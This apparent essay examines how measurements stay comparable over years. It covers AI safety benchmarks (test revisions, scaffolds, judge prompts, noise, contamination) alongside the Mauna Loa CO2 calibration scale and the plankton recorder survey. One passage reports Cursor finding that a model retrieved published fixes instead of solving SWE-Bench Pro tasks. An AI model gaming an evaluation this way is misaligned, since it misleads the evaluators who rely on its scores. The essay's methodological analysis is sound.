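# Keeping AI safety measurements comparable over many years

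## What must stay fixed for two measurements to be compared

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers, government institutes and independent researchers run on AI models, usually around a model's release. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Others measure behavior, such as how often a model helps a user who asks for instructions to hurt someone. Companies act on the results. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the decisions that need accurate measurement include those made under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models.

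Suppose a company's new model does better on a safety test than last year's model did, but the maintainers revised the test in between. The new model may be safer, or the revised test may be easier or more leniently scored, and we can't tell which from the two published numbers alone. Other fields have long faced this problem. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958 and counted plankton from merchant ships since 1931, through changes of equipment, staff and funder. Each of these records is a series, which is a set of measurements of the same quantity, repeated over time and meant for comparison. A series is useful only to the extent that it has comparability, meaning that a difference between two results reflects the thing measured rather than the instrument.

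### The parts of an AI evaluation

The instrument in an AI test is everything that turns a model's behaviour into a number: the questions, the code that runs them, the tools the model gets and the scoring. Changing any of these can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

Many test questions are faulty, so maintainers repair them. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a 43% error rate in the three lower tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Questions can also change even if nobody edits them. Terminal-Bench (2026), a project that tests how well models use a computer's command line, found that nine of 89 tasks relied on outside software or data that had since changed.

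The code that sends tasks to the model and collects the results must stay fixed, and for long tasks so must the hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one model on one set of Terminal-Bench tasks and varied only the limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the loosest limits than under the strictest. Scores can also depend on which company's servers run the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the same open model scored differently from one company to another, partly because some servers cut answers short or returned errors.

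When a test has the model act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, it also needs a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control loop through which the model acts. Estimates of how much the scaffold matters vary. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, changed only the scaffold on a test for AI assistants and saw one model's accuracy move by as much as 28 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under its developer's own. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model. Accuracy barely moved for two of the three models, while the third lost 5.8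 to 7.5 points under one scaffold. The effect therefore seems to depend on which model is paired with which scaffold. This makes measurements harder to compare than a large constant effect would, because a constant effect could be subtracted.

A fixed scoring rule gives the same answer the same score every time, but the rule may be wrong. For example, one Terminal-Bench task required a database query in one language, while its checking program was written for another. Open-ended answers need either human scorers or a judge model, which is an AI model that scores another model's answers.

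People's standards for an acceptable answer can change over time, even when their ranking of the models does not. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one or call both bad. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share also rose when the same person voted on the same pair at different times. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when the data were densest.

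The wording of a judge model's instructions can change the scores it gives. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of one judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and used them to score six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a common safety test. Depending on the wording, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1. Keeping the judge and its instructions fixed does not fully solve the problem, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers do worse on those of another model, which uses language differently.

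Some benchmark maintainers now record all of these parts together. Each release of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, fixes the tasks, code, websites and machine images, and its makers allow comparisons only between results from the same release.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of safety test by what they measure: capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. In a capability test, the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance, and a low score may only mean that the setup was too restrictive. In a safety-behaviour test, which measures propensity, the evaluator presents a situation and records what the model does.

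Neither result can replace the other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest. One result can also improve while the other worsens. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2 and may therefore rate worse on safety, since it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

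Capability and behaviour tests both need to be repeated across model generations, meaning the successive releases in a developer's line of models. Repeated capability tests show how fast models are approaching a level that calls for stronger safeguards. Behaviour tests need repeating because each generation goes through new training and may not behave well even if the previous one did. *The Moving Target* (2026) ran one unchanged set of trust tests on openly available models from four product lines, with three generations in each.

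### Splitting an observed change

A difference between two scores has three sources:

observed change = change in the model + change in the instrument + noise

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) gives a longer version of this breakdown, in which a score depends on the model's underlying ability, the test and its version, the prompts or scaffold, the computing budget, the judge and an error term.

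In an invented example, model A scores 60 on version 1 of a test, and a year later model B scores 75 on version 2, an observed change of 15 points. The evaluators then run A on version 2, and it scores 68. Leaving noise aside, 8 of the 15 points come from the change in the test, because A itself did not change. The other 7 are B's lead over A on version 2, so they come from the difference between the models.

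Noise can easily be as large as that lead. If the test has 100 pass-or-fail questions, the standard error of a score *p* is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/100, which is 4.7 points for A's 68, 4.3 for B's 75, and about 6.4 for the gap between them if the errors are independent. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, guidance for users of a public collection of tests, recommends treating differences within about two standard errors as noise. By that rule, a test would need about 330 questions to distinguish a 7-point lead from noise, or fewer if both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones.

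Agents add another kind of noise, because the same model in the same setup takes a different path each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a coding test and found that a single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an exact rerun on 15 tasks scored 0.867, while the original scored 0.733, a difference of two tasks. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found that in 42% of their setups some runs finished the task in time and others did not. They recommend about five runs for each setup.

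### When a revision helps one model more

The split into 7 and 8 assumes that the revision affects both models equally, which is unknown because nobody in the example ran model B on version 1.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 68 |
| Model B, if the revision helps both equally | 67 | 75 |
| Model B, if the revision helps B more | 63 | 75 |

Suppose the revision was a longer time limit, and B makes good use of the extra time while A tends to get stuck early. B might then have scored 63 on version 1. The revision would have raised A's score by 8 points and B's by 12, widening B's lead from 3 points to 7. The 7-point lead still holds for version 2, but the 8-point gain can't be used to convert every model's score. An analyst who added 8 to every old score to extend the curve would convert B's 63 to 71, when B actually scores 75 on version 2.

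In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models a much larger budget, meaning the amount of text they can read and write, than tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of six models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues advise comparing generations of models at matched budgets, over a wide range of budgets. Wiedmann and colleagues likewise found that extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

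The 2026 revision of Terminal-Bench shows what this does to a set of published scores. The maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, in some cases by raising limits on time or memory, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists fourteen pairs of model and scaffold on both versions. Five of them:

| Model and scaffold | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, Terminus 2 | 37.8 | 36.9 | −0.9 |
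| Opus 4.6, Terminus 2 | 62.9 | 63.8 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 76.0 | 77.3 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 73.3 | 79.1 | +5.8 |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 58.0 | 70.1 | +12.1 |

The fourteen changes average 4.8 points, but using that average for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code would be off by more than 7 points. GPT-5.4 is ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex on the old version and behind it on the new one, though both gaps are small enough to be noise. The two scaffolds for Opus 4.6 also switch order, which is harder to attribute to chance.

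### Why tests wear out, and how to join the pieces

AI tests stop being useful too soon for an unchanged test to keep measurements comparable over many years. One cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which raises its score without raising its ability. Contamination changes what the test measures even when its files stay the same, and it favours newer models, whose training data are more likely to include a test that has been public for years. The usual defence is held-out items, questions that the test's owner keeps secret so that they can be reused.

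Answers can also leak while a test is running. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the projects' edit histories, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The other cause is saturation, when models score so near the top of a test that it no longer separates them. Terminal-Bench counts a single task as saturated only when every model class in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that most tests stay useful for months, and very good ones for a year or two. A test loses precision well before it saturates. In a toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest FrontierMath problems fixes a model's place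 on a general ability scale to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% fixes it only to within 4. Behaviour tests can saturate too. In Zhang's experiment, none of the six models gave a harmful answer to any harassment request, so that category could not separate them.

Since tests have to change, comparability depends on how old and new results are linked. An overlap is a period or sample in which the old and new instruments measure the same thing, which lets evaluators estimate the difference between them. Linking uses that estimate to join results from the two instruments into one series. The simplest link adds a constant. Costa checks whether a constant is enough by fitting a line, new score = α + β × old score, on a suitable scale. If β is 1, the revision moved every model's score by the same amount. Otherwise, it stretched or compressed the scale, as Costa found for the change of test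 suite at METR, an evaluation group.

The value of β can depend on the scale used for the scores. For six models that had taken both MMLU, a well-known knowledge test, and its harder successor, β was 1.31 on raw percentages and 0.98 after a standard transformation for scores with a floor and a ceiling. Six models are also too few to detect a 10% departure from 1. Costa estimates that this would take 23 to 31 models that had taken both tests.

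Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, propose that maintainers run a common group of models on both the old and new versions of a benchmark at each revision. If the models' scores shift by roughly the same amount and their ranking holds, maintainers may present the versions as one linked series; otherwise they should start a new one. By that standard, the Terminal-Bench revision looks more like the start of a new series.

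Evaluators can also avoid conversion. They can backfill, which means running older models on the current version of a test, as they did with model A. Or they can freeze a test, which means running newer models on an old, unchanged version. For model B, this would fill the missing cell in the table. Backfilling costs money and is possible only while the old model can still be run. A frozen test keeps all its faults and remains open to contamination and saturation. Terminal-Bench limits the cost by sorting revisions by what they change. Changes to the tasks or computing limits require new runs, changes to the scoring require only regrading saved runs, and changes to the documentation require neither. Inspect Evals uses version numbers to mark changes that affect comparability.

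Unchanged models can also serve as a baseline for checking human scorers. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how harshly people scored each month. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Four questions for any long series

These methods are well understood, but whether anyone applies them year after year depends on the organisation responsible for the test. Four questions apply to any long-running measurement programme, including plankton surveys and AI model tests.

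An overlap is easy to cut from a budget because it means running two instruments at once without producing a new result.

How are changes made? A maintainer may announce a revision in advance, number it and measure its effect, or may simply replace the files.

Protecting an AI test mainly means keeping its questions out of training data. Other measurement programmes have to guard against different kinds of interference, such as pressure from people who would prefer a different result.

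A developer whose new model looks good on a revised test has little reason to pay to rerun the old model. A series of measurements is less likely to break when someone with money or authority needs next year's figure to be comparable with this year's.

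## Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa since 1958

Mauna Loa is a volcano in Hawaii with a weather observatory 3,394 metres above sea level. In March 1958 Charles David Keeling, a geochemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, began measuring carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air there. *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025) gives the first reading as 313 parts per million (molecules of CO2 per million molecules of dry air) and the level in May 2025 as 427.6. Keeling died in 2005, and his son Ralph, who wrote the article with Eric Morgan, took over the programme. By then another laboratory managed the reference gases, and the sponsors had changed many times. Climate scientists still treat 313 and 427.6 as values of the same quantity, mainly because of how they check their analysers.

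Keeling first had to find air that local sources didn't affect much. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024), a network of 15 stations in Scandinavia got readings that varied from day to day because a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep could change the carbon dioxide level. Keeling consistently measured about 310 ppm at remote places in California. Mauna Loa has similarly clean air because ocean surrounds it, but gas from the volcano's vents caused spikes in the early record, and Keeling had to find their source.

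The measurement also has to be very precise. The global level rose by an average of 2.5 ppm a year from 2016 to 2025, according to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency for weather and the oceans, in figures reposted in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026). Differences between remote stations are small too, and scientists use them to work out where land and sea release or absorb CO2. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, therefore wants laboratories to agree to within 0.1 ppm in the Northern Hemisphere, about 1/4,000 of today's level, and 0.05 ppm in the Southern.

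### From the analyser to nineteen cylinders

A typical analyser shines infrared light through a sample of air and measures how much of it the CO2 absorbs. Its raw output has to be converted to a concentration, and the relation between the two can shift over time. Staff therefore run air from tanks with known CO2 concentrations through the same analyser. Suppose tanks at 410 and 420 ppm give outputs of 50 and 60 units, and outside air gives 54. If the response is roughly linear over that range, the outside air contains about 414 ppm. A station can replace its analyser without breaking the record, as long as the values assigned to the tanks are right.

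Those values come from a chain of comparisons, which Hall, Crotwell and colleagues (2021), in *Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration scale*, describe in detail:

| Air | How staff determine its CO2 level |
|---|---|
| Outside air at a station | Comparison with tertiary standards, the tanks that NOAA uses itself and sends to other laboratories |
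| Tertiary standards | Comparison with secondary standards |
| Secondary standards | Comparison with primary standards |
| Primary standards: 19 cylinders from about 250 to 800 ppm | A direct physical measurement every two or three years |

NOAA uses secondary standards to make its primary cylinders last. Every comparison uses up gas, and the CO2 level in a cylinder can rise slowly when the pressure gets low. Fourteen of the 19 primary cylinders have been in service since 1993.

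For the direct measurement, staff use a manometer, a device for measuring gas pressure. They fill a glass vessel of about six litres with air from a cylinder and record its pressure and temperature. Then they pump the air through traps cooled with liquid nitrogen, which freezes out the CO2, and let the CO2 evaporate into a vessel of about seven millilitres. There they record pressure and temperature again. Since the amount of a gas is nearly proportional to pressure × volume ÷ temperature, the CO2 fraction is approximately

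(*P*small × *V*small ÷ *T*small) ÷ (*P*large × *V*large ÷ *T*large)

with small corrections, for example for nitrous oxide. The result depends on pressures, temperatures and the ratio of the two volumes, so it doesn't rely on anybody's earlier CO2 measurement. Before each round of measurements, NOAA has its thermometers and pressure gauge checked against national standards.

An accident in 2014 tested this arrangement when staff damaged the small vessel during maintenance. Replacing it made the ratio of the volumes 2% larger. Without a correction, this would have shifted a reading of 400 ppm by about 8 ppm, which is more than the global rise over three years. NOAA measured the new ratio and then remeasured the same cylinders. For cylinders from 250 to 520 ppm, the 2015 results differed from the 2012 results by an average of 0.03 ppm.

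The cylinders serve as a baseline, as an unchanged AI model can, but a baseline may itself change. NOAA replaced one primary cylinder in 2010 because its CO2 level was drifting. Hall and colleagues found no significant drift in the others in this range, but they can't detect a drift slower than about 0.08 ppm per decade. An undetected drift that small is tolerable when atmospheric CO2 is changing by about 25 ppm per decade.

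### Who keeps the scale

The reference scale consists of the primary cylinders and their assigned values. Scripps kept the scale and supplied tanks to other laboratories until 1995, when the laboratories in the WMO's programme voted to give the job to NOAA. Scripps assigned the first values to NOAA's cylinders from 1992 to 1995. NOAA then used a mixture of both laboratories' results from 1996 to 2000, and relied on its own from 2001.

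Scripps Institution of Oceanography and NOAA both still measure the air at Mauna Loa. NOAA also has more than 50 other stations around the world, and Scripps has about a dozen. Scripps's *Keeling Curve Lessons* reports that Charles David Keeling defended the duplication because NOAA's programme might run into trouble one day and the measurements were important enough to make twice in at least one place. The second set of measurements also serves as a check, since if one laboratory mishandles its samples, its results should differ from the other's. Scripps still maintains its own scale, so comparing the results can also expose errors in the reference gases.

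The NOAA and Scripps programmes use separate instruments but are not fully independent. NOAA runs the observatory, collects samples for Scripps, and gives Scripps an annual grant.

### The revision from X2007 to X2019

NOAA adopted the X2007 scale in 2007 and replaced it with X2019 in February 2021. It made the change mainly because two errors in the manometer results had each made the assigned values too low.

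One was a software error. Real gases deviate slightly from the simple proportionality above, by an amount that depends on temperature. The program had applied the correction for 320 kelvin to gas at 310 kelvin, which lowered results by about 0.03 ppm at 400 ppm.

The larger error came from the rubber seals of the small vessel, which seem to absorb CO2. The pressure in the vessel rises as the frozen CO2 warms up, reaches a maximum and then slowly falls. NOAA had taken the maximum as the result, but some gas had already escaped into the seals by then. Hall and colleagues estimated the rate of loss from the later fall in pressure. In one run, they estimated that 0.0074 ppm was lost per minute for 19.5 minutes before the maximum, so the correction was 0.14 ppm.

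Together the corrections raised values by about 0.18 ppm at 400 ppm. NOAA went back to the manometer's original temperature and pressure files, which began in 1996, rather than adding a constant to everything it had published. It corrected 93% of the measurements. For the rest, the files were missing or too short, or the data looked abnormal. Staff used the new values for the primary cylinders to recalculate the secondary standards, then the tertiary standards, and then NOAA's atmospheric measurements back to about 1979.

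This revealed mistakes that adding a constant would not have fixed. A table listed one primary cylinder at 389.55 ppm instead of 389.64 ppm, which is close to the atmospheric CO2 level in the years when X2007 was in use. From January 2008 to September 2009, NOAA also used a secondary standard without correcting for its drift of about 0.2 ppm in two years, so every tank that staff checked against it in that period got a value that was too low.

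Some laboratories can't recalculate their records from raw data. For them, Hall and colleagues provide a line:

X2019 = 1.00079 × X2007 − 0.142

This is the same kind of link as Costa's line for AI benchmarks, with a slope very close to 1. It adds 0.13 ppm at 340 ppm, 0.17 at 400 and 0.19 at 425. It comes within 0.05 ppm of the full recalculation for 94% of tertiary standards between 320 and 460 ppm. According to NOAA, applying the line to its atmospheric records would give results 0.03 ppm too low on average, and up to 0.09 ppm too low in some years. An error of 0.09 ppm is nearly all of the WMO's 0.1 ppm tolerance, so recalculation is worth the effort when the raw data exist.

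The best evidence that X2019 is an improvement comes from a comparison with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which prepares reference gases by weighing their ingredients, without a manometer. The two agencies exchanged 30 tanks in 2010. NOAA's values on X2007 were 0.19 ± 0.03 ppm lower than NIST's, but on X2019 the average difference is 0.0 ± 0.03 ppm.

An overlap between instruments supports the same conclusion. In 2016 NOAA switched from infrared analysers to laser spectroscopy for assigning values to tanks, and ran tanks on both systems for about 12 months. On the X2007 scale, the systems disagreed by an amount that depended on the CO2 level, and at the time NOAA couldn't rule out a problem in how the older system handled gas. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Hall and colleagues recalculated both sets of results on X2019, so the cause was the values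 assigned to the reference cylinders. Without the overlap, the disagreement might have looked like a small change in the atmosphere.

Hall and colleagues still put the uncertainty of a value on X2019 at 0.17 ppm at 400 ppm, about as large as the revision itself. This matters less for comparing measurements, since an error in the scale affects all of them almost equally. X2007 was too low the whole time it was in use, but people who used it consistently got the trend almost exactly right. A rise from 340 to 425 ppm on X2007 is only 0.07 ppm larger on X2019, a difference of less than 0.1%.

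### A false rise from mixed scales

They would have got it wrong by changing scales partway through. NOAA asks laboratories to keep each record on one clearly noted scale, either X2007 or X2019, and never on a mixture. In this invented example, the air at a station goes up by 2.5 ppm in a year, and the line above supplies the conversion:

| Scale used | Year 1 | Year 2 | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
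| X2007 in both years | 410.00 | 412.50 | 2.50 |
| X2019 in both years | 410.18 | 412.68 | 2.50 |
| X2007, then X2019 | 410.00 | 412.68 | 2.68 |

The mixed record makes the rise look 7% faster than it was. NOAA gives the global increase during 2025 as 2.06 ± 0.08 ppm, so a false increase of 0.18 ppm would be more than twice the stated uncertainty. Over ten years, the same error would be less than 1% of the total rise. The error matters more in comparisons between places. If one station had switched to X2019 and its neighbour hadn't, the difference could be mistaken for a real source of CO2 near the first station.

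Laboratories can easily convert a record entirely on X2007 later with the conversion line, but a mixed record is much harder to repair, particularly if nobody noted when the switch happened. NOAA kept calculating X2007 values until the end of 2022 so that laboratories could switch cleanly, although its official certificates gave only X2019. The WMO's laboratories had agreed to aim to convert within a year of the new scale's release.

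Hall and colleagues acknowledge that NOAA did not rigorously document its scales before X2007. Those scales depended partly on values that Scripps occasionally revised, and it is now difficult to determine how the revisions affected the tanks that NOAA sent out. To estimate the possible error, Hall and colleagues had to use records of NOAA's original values kept by laboratories in Australia, New Zealand and Canada.

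NOAA's own measurements from before about 1980 remain on whichever Scripps scale was in use at the time. The tanks of that period held CO2 in nitrogen instead of air, which changes an analyser's response. The uncertainty in correcting for this is large compared with any likely difference between the scales. The early record is therefore less exact than the rest, but not by enough to cast doubt on a rise of more than 100 ppm.

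### Decades of short grants

Nobody planned a record of this length. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a research effort by 67 countries, provided the money. Keeling recalled that one aim was to establish a level that scientists could check again 10 or 20 years later. Roger Revelle, who hired Keeling at Scripps, favoured large surveys about once a decade. Scripps' *Keeling Curve Lessons* points out that with only a few widely spaced measurements, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the later ones were consistent with the earlier ones. A continuous record makes an abrupt change of instrument much easier to spot.

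The initial funding ran low in November 1958, after less than a year of measurements. Hans Suess, a colleague, asked Revelle to transfer about $10,000 from Suess's research to Keeling's. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) then began to support the work.

In 1963 Congress cut the federal budget, and the Weather Bureau, which ran the observatory, had to stop funding research that didn't directly serve forecasting. Keeling gave up continuous measurements in Antarctica, and managers told the staff on Mauna Loa that the station would probably close. Keeling got enough money from the NSF to continue, but the record has a gap in 1964. Scripps attributes the gap to the budget cuts, and the American Institute of Physics adds that the analyser broke down that spring. Both causes probably contributed. Keeling used the breakdown to argue for hiring a full-time technician. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's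 *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* (2025) quotes his 1998 autobiography, in which he concluded that programmes like his "have no particular priority in the funding world".

The NSF was an awkward sponsor because its purpose was to pay for discoveries. Its officials told Keeling they wouldn't support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. They once asked him to separate his basic research from the routine work so that another agency could pay for the routine work, and he didn't reply. Morgan and Keeling report that one NSF programme manager demanded two discoveries a year from the record as a condition of funding. They think the problem is general, because funders like to be associated with groundbreaking work and a long series by definition continues something scientists have done before.

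Keeling's discoveries included evidence that the growing season in the Northern Hemisphere had lengthened. That finding required decades of data, so a schedule of two discoveries a year could not have produced it. A funder who judged the programme by its most recent results would have undervalued it for most of its history.

The worst funding crisis came around 1980. Officials at the NSF and NOAA had been trying to move all CO2 monitoring to NOAA, and the NSF decided to end its support for Keeling's work. By the start of 1981 Keeling seemed to have run out of sponsors. The director of Scripps appealed to Edward Frieman, the head of research at the Department of Energy, who agreed to pay. Within months the new Reagan administration planned to cancel that funding too. Al Gore, then a member of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on climate research in March 1981, and after bad publicity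 the administration let the monitoring continue.

Morgan and Keeling list the programme's sponsors over the years. Besides the Weather Bureau, the Geophysical Year committee, the NSF, NOAA and the Department of Energy, the list includes NIST, two UN bodies, the California Space Institute, a research institute funded by electricity companies, the oil company BP and the charity Schmidt Sciences. Scripps sees this range of sponsors as an advantage, because a university can look for money in many places when one agency changes its priorities. The disadvantage is that none of them was responsible for the whole record.

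The program still had funding problems after it became famous. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reports that Ralph Keeling received about $700,000 a year from the NSF and the Department of Energy until the NSF stopped paying, then continued on about $350,000 with fewer staff. Physics Today's *Atmospheric monitoring program suffers funding loss* (2013) reports that Scripps appealed for donations on Twitter that year.

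### The threat to NOAA since 2025

The latest threat is to NOAA's programme, the larger of the two. The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed eliminating NOAA's research office, which includes the observatory on Mauna Loa and the Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, where NOAA keeps the CO2 scale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026), Congress kept the office in January 2026 but gave it nearly 10% less than the estimate for the previous year and moved some of its programmes to the National Weather Service.

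The administration tried again a few months later. According to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the office had $649 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration requested nothing for it in 2027. The request would also cut sustained ocean observations by 79%. NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, told the committee that much of the agency's internal research would move to other offices. But Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* reports that the request would end funding for the measurement network, including Mauna Loa. The laboratory had also recently had to furlough staff during a pause in federal grants that ended on 16 April 2026.

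By late 2026 Congress seemed likely to reject the elimination a second time. Gerard (2026) wrote in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* on 14 November that the Senate's draft rejected it and kept most of the office's programmes at the same funding or slightly more. The full Senate, the House and the president still had to approve the draft. The measurements continue. NOAA published its global figure for 2025, 425.62 ppm, in October 2026. In September, Viste (2026), in *Counting his years in CO2*, described the Scripps record as approaching its seventieth year.

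If NOAA's network closed, Scripps probably couldn't take its place. Morgan and Keeling expect that the loss of NOAA's research office would also end their own ability to update the record. In 1963 Charles David Keeling could turn to the NSF when the Weather Bureau cut its spending. Ralph Keeling told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that such backup funding is now in doubt, because the NSF and NASA face cuts at the same time as NOAA.

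### Did one scientist save the record?

The Mauna Loa record is often described as one man's achievement, and Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Charles David Keeling Biography* credits his persistence. The evidence supports this for the first 15 years or so. Scripps believes the programme would have ended in 1964 if Keeling hadn't fought for it, and the American Institute of Physics judges that nobody else was as skilled or as dedicated. Even in those years, he needed help from people with money or influence. Harry Wexler of the Weather Bureau found funds for analysers that most of Keeling's senior colleagues thought needlessly expensive, and Suess gave up part of a grant. The University of California paid for salaries and buildings throughout.

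A founder's persistence also doesn't guarantee a successor. Ralph Keeling continued the programme after his father's death because, as he told Hawaiʻi Public Radio, "I couldn't bring myself to shut it down". Few programmes can count on the founder's child becoming an expert in the same field. Morgan and Keeling estimate that fewer than 30 people make sustained measurements of atmospheric CO2, and they say few students want to learn the work.

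NOAA's programme made the measurement less dependent on the Keelings. By 1980 NOAA had its own CO2 record, so Keeling's later struggles were mostly to keep the Scripps programme alive, and CO2 measurements would probably have continued without it. But NOAA's reference values came from Scripps until the 1990s. If Scripps had closed in 1981, NOAA would have had to take over the calibration more than a decade early, before it had its present primary cylinders. Merging the programmes, as officials wanted, would have removed apparent duplication but also the laboratory that NOAA relied on for accuracy.

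The shared scale may have mattered as much as either programme. Hundreds of groups can measure CO2 with ordinary analysers, and their results are comparable because their tanks trace back to the same cylinders. In principle, a new group could continue the record after a closure if someone maintained the scale. NIST's close agreement with X2019 suggests that another institution could re-establish the scale. But Morgan and Keeling write that only Scripps and NOAA have ever prepared and distributed the reference tanks for the whole field, and the 2025 proposal threatened both.

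The contribution of public data is harder to judge. Sharing values with other laboratories clearly helped NOAA reconstruct its own poorly documented scales. Having a famous public graph probably also made cancelling the programme more embarrassing in 1981 and raising donations easier in 2013. Yet Morgan and Keeling think that fame can make funding harder to get, because agencies organise their programmes by region or discipline and few accept responsibility for measuring the planet as a whole. It is also unclear whether the graph persuaded Congress in 2026. At the April hearing Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, objected to cuts in grants for severe weather warnings, after floods in Texas had killed 135 people the previous summer. CO2 monitoring may have kept its funding partly because it shares a budget with research on storms and floods.

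## Plankton counts from merchant ships since 1931

Plankton are organisms that drift in the sea, most of them too small to study without a microscope. Phytoplankton live by photosynthesis, and zooplankton are small animals that feed on phytoplankton and on each other. Alister Hardy, a British marine biologist, wanted to map plankton over large areas, partly to explain why fish stocks rose and fell. In 1931 he had a ship tow a sampling device across the North Sea. The Continuous Plankton Recorder (CPR) Survey has used much the same device ever since, apart from a break around the Second World War. By the end of 2020, 278 ships had towed recorders a total of more than 7 million nautical miles.

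The survey has no equivalent of NOAA's gas cylinders, because nobody can store a standard sample of live plankton and run it through the recorder every few years. Its staff have tried to keep the series comparable mainly by not changing the method. Reid, Colebrook and colleagues describe this in *The Continuous Plankton Recorder* as a deliberate policy covering both sampling and analysis.

### How the survey turns seawater into counts

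The recorder is a torpedo-shaped metal box. Water enters through a square opening about 1.2 cm wide and passes through a band of silk with a 0.27 mm mesh. The passing water turns a propeller that winds the silk slowly forward. A second band of silk covers the catch, and both bands roll into a tank of formaldehyde, which preserves the plankton.

In the laboratory, staff cut the silk into sections that each represent 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) of sea. An opening of that size would take in about 2.7 cubic metres of water over that distance, though the survey's usual figure is 3.

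Reid (2001) explains in *Climate change and the Continuous Plankton Recorder survey* that the ships' crews launch and recover the recorders themselves. The ships are making these voyages anyway, so the survey can cover far more sea than it could with research vessels. *North Atlantic warming over six decades drives decreases in krill abundance* describes a network of about 50 routes, sampled monthly with the help of some 30 shipping companies.

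Trained analysts count the plankton under a microscope. *Long-Term Trends in Calcifying Plankton and pH in the North Sea* explains that they look at 20 fields of view on each section and record only whether a phytoplankton species is present in each field. If cells are scattered at random, a species present in a share *p* of the fields averages −ln(1 − *p*) cells per field, which is about 0.7 for 10 fields out of 20 and about 3 for 19. A species present in all 20 could have any higher density, so this count can saturate, like an AI test that has become too easy. Analysts count zooplankton individually, the small ones on the silk and those longer than 2 mm after removing them from it.

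### What changed anyway

The mesh size has stayed the same, and the counting rules have stayed nearly the same. *Long-Term Trends in Calcifying Plankton* calls the method virtually unchanged since 1931, while *Mismatch between marine plankton range movements and the velocity of climate change* says only that the analysis has been consistent since 1958. It is therefore safer to compare only counts made since 1958.

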